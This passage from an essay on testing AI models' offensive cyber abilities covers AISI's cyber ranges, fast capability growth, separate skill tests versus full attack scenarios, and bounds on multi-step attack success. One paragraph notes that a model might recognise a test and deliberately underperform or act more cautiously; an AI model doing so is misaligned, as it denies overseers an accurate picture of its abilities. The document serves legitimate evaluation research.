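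AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Those cases lie outside the tested range, but the range should be much easier to extend here than for nuclear winter, because AISI can add defenders to a simulated network.

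The greater difficulty is that test results soon go out of date. A gram of fresh soot absorbs as much light today as it did when Bond and Bergstrom reviewed the measurements in 2006, but AI models keep improving. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, a task eight times too long for today's models would come within reach in about 14 months. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the better-protected network took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Testers who argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe because it can't complete a necessary step therefore need to state how long that argument will hold, and repeat it for each new version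 of the model.

Unlike soot, an AI model might also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. It might do worse than it could, making an ability seem missing, or act more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. More runs would not correct either error if the model recognised the test every time. Testers can make the tests more realistic or look for signs that a model is holding back, but they cannot tell from a low score alone whether it lacks the ability.

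### Are separate tests still worth running?

Critics object to separate challenges for different reasons. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that the challenges are too simple and unrealistic and poorly represent defenders who monitor their systems. RAND's researchers, who also want tests with active defenders, add that models may soon solve nearly all of the challenges. The scores would then no longer distinguish between models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* puts Mythos Preview in the same top group as several other models on AISI's easier tasks, although none of those other models had completed the 32 steps.

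Separate checks can also miss weaknesses in the systems people want to protect. In one project, AISI found that an ordinary user of a computer system could reach other users' data by chaining five independent steps. Its engineers thought routine review would probably have missed the route. A reviewer who looked at each step separately might have approved all five.

Separate tests are still worth running because they are cheaper, so testers can run many more of them. AISI has 96 separate tasks, and experts have timed themselves on over a third of them, which makes it possible to track progress over years. In its study of downloadable models, AISI treated the comparison based on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had so few networks. Difficult tasks also stay informative for longer. The Decoder reports that on a harder set, Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent, GPT-5.4 52.4 percent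 and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6 percent. GPT-5.5 may have scored highest, and it was the second model to complete the 32-step attack, so on this set the models with the highest separate scores were also the ones that completed the attack.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sensibly calls for tests of whole scenarios alongside harder tests of specific skills. The skill tests may help explain why a model fails a scenario, and the scenarios can show whether a model that passes every skill test can combine those skills.

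Separate test results can also set limits on how often a whole chain succeeds, even if the steps are not independent, provided the measured rates hold inside the chain. A chain cannot succeed more often than its hardest step, and its failure rate cannot exceed the sum of its steps' failure rates. If each of 32 steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, the whole attack must succeed between 36 and 98 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, the limits are 0 and 90 percent, a range too wide to be of much use. In the biology trial, no more than 16 percent of the people with AI could have completed the core sequence, because only 16 percent assembled the DNA.

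A very low success rate at one step is therefore useful evidence even when the other steps are uncertain. But the rate has to account for everything a real attacker could use at that step, such as a larger budget, repeated tries, an expert's advice or a second model. AISI did not measure how much the models in its December test could help a human attacker, so even if the models had failed, that would not have shown that a human attacker using them would fail.
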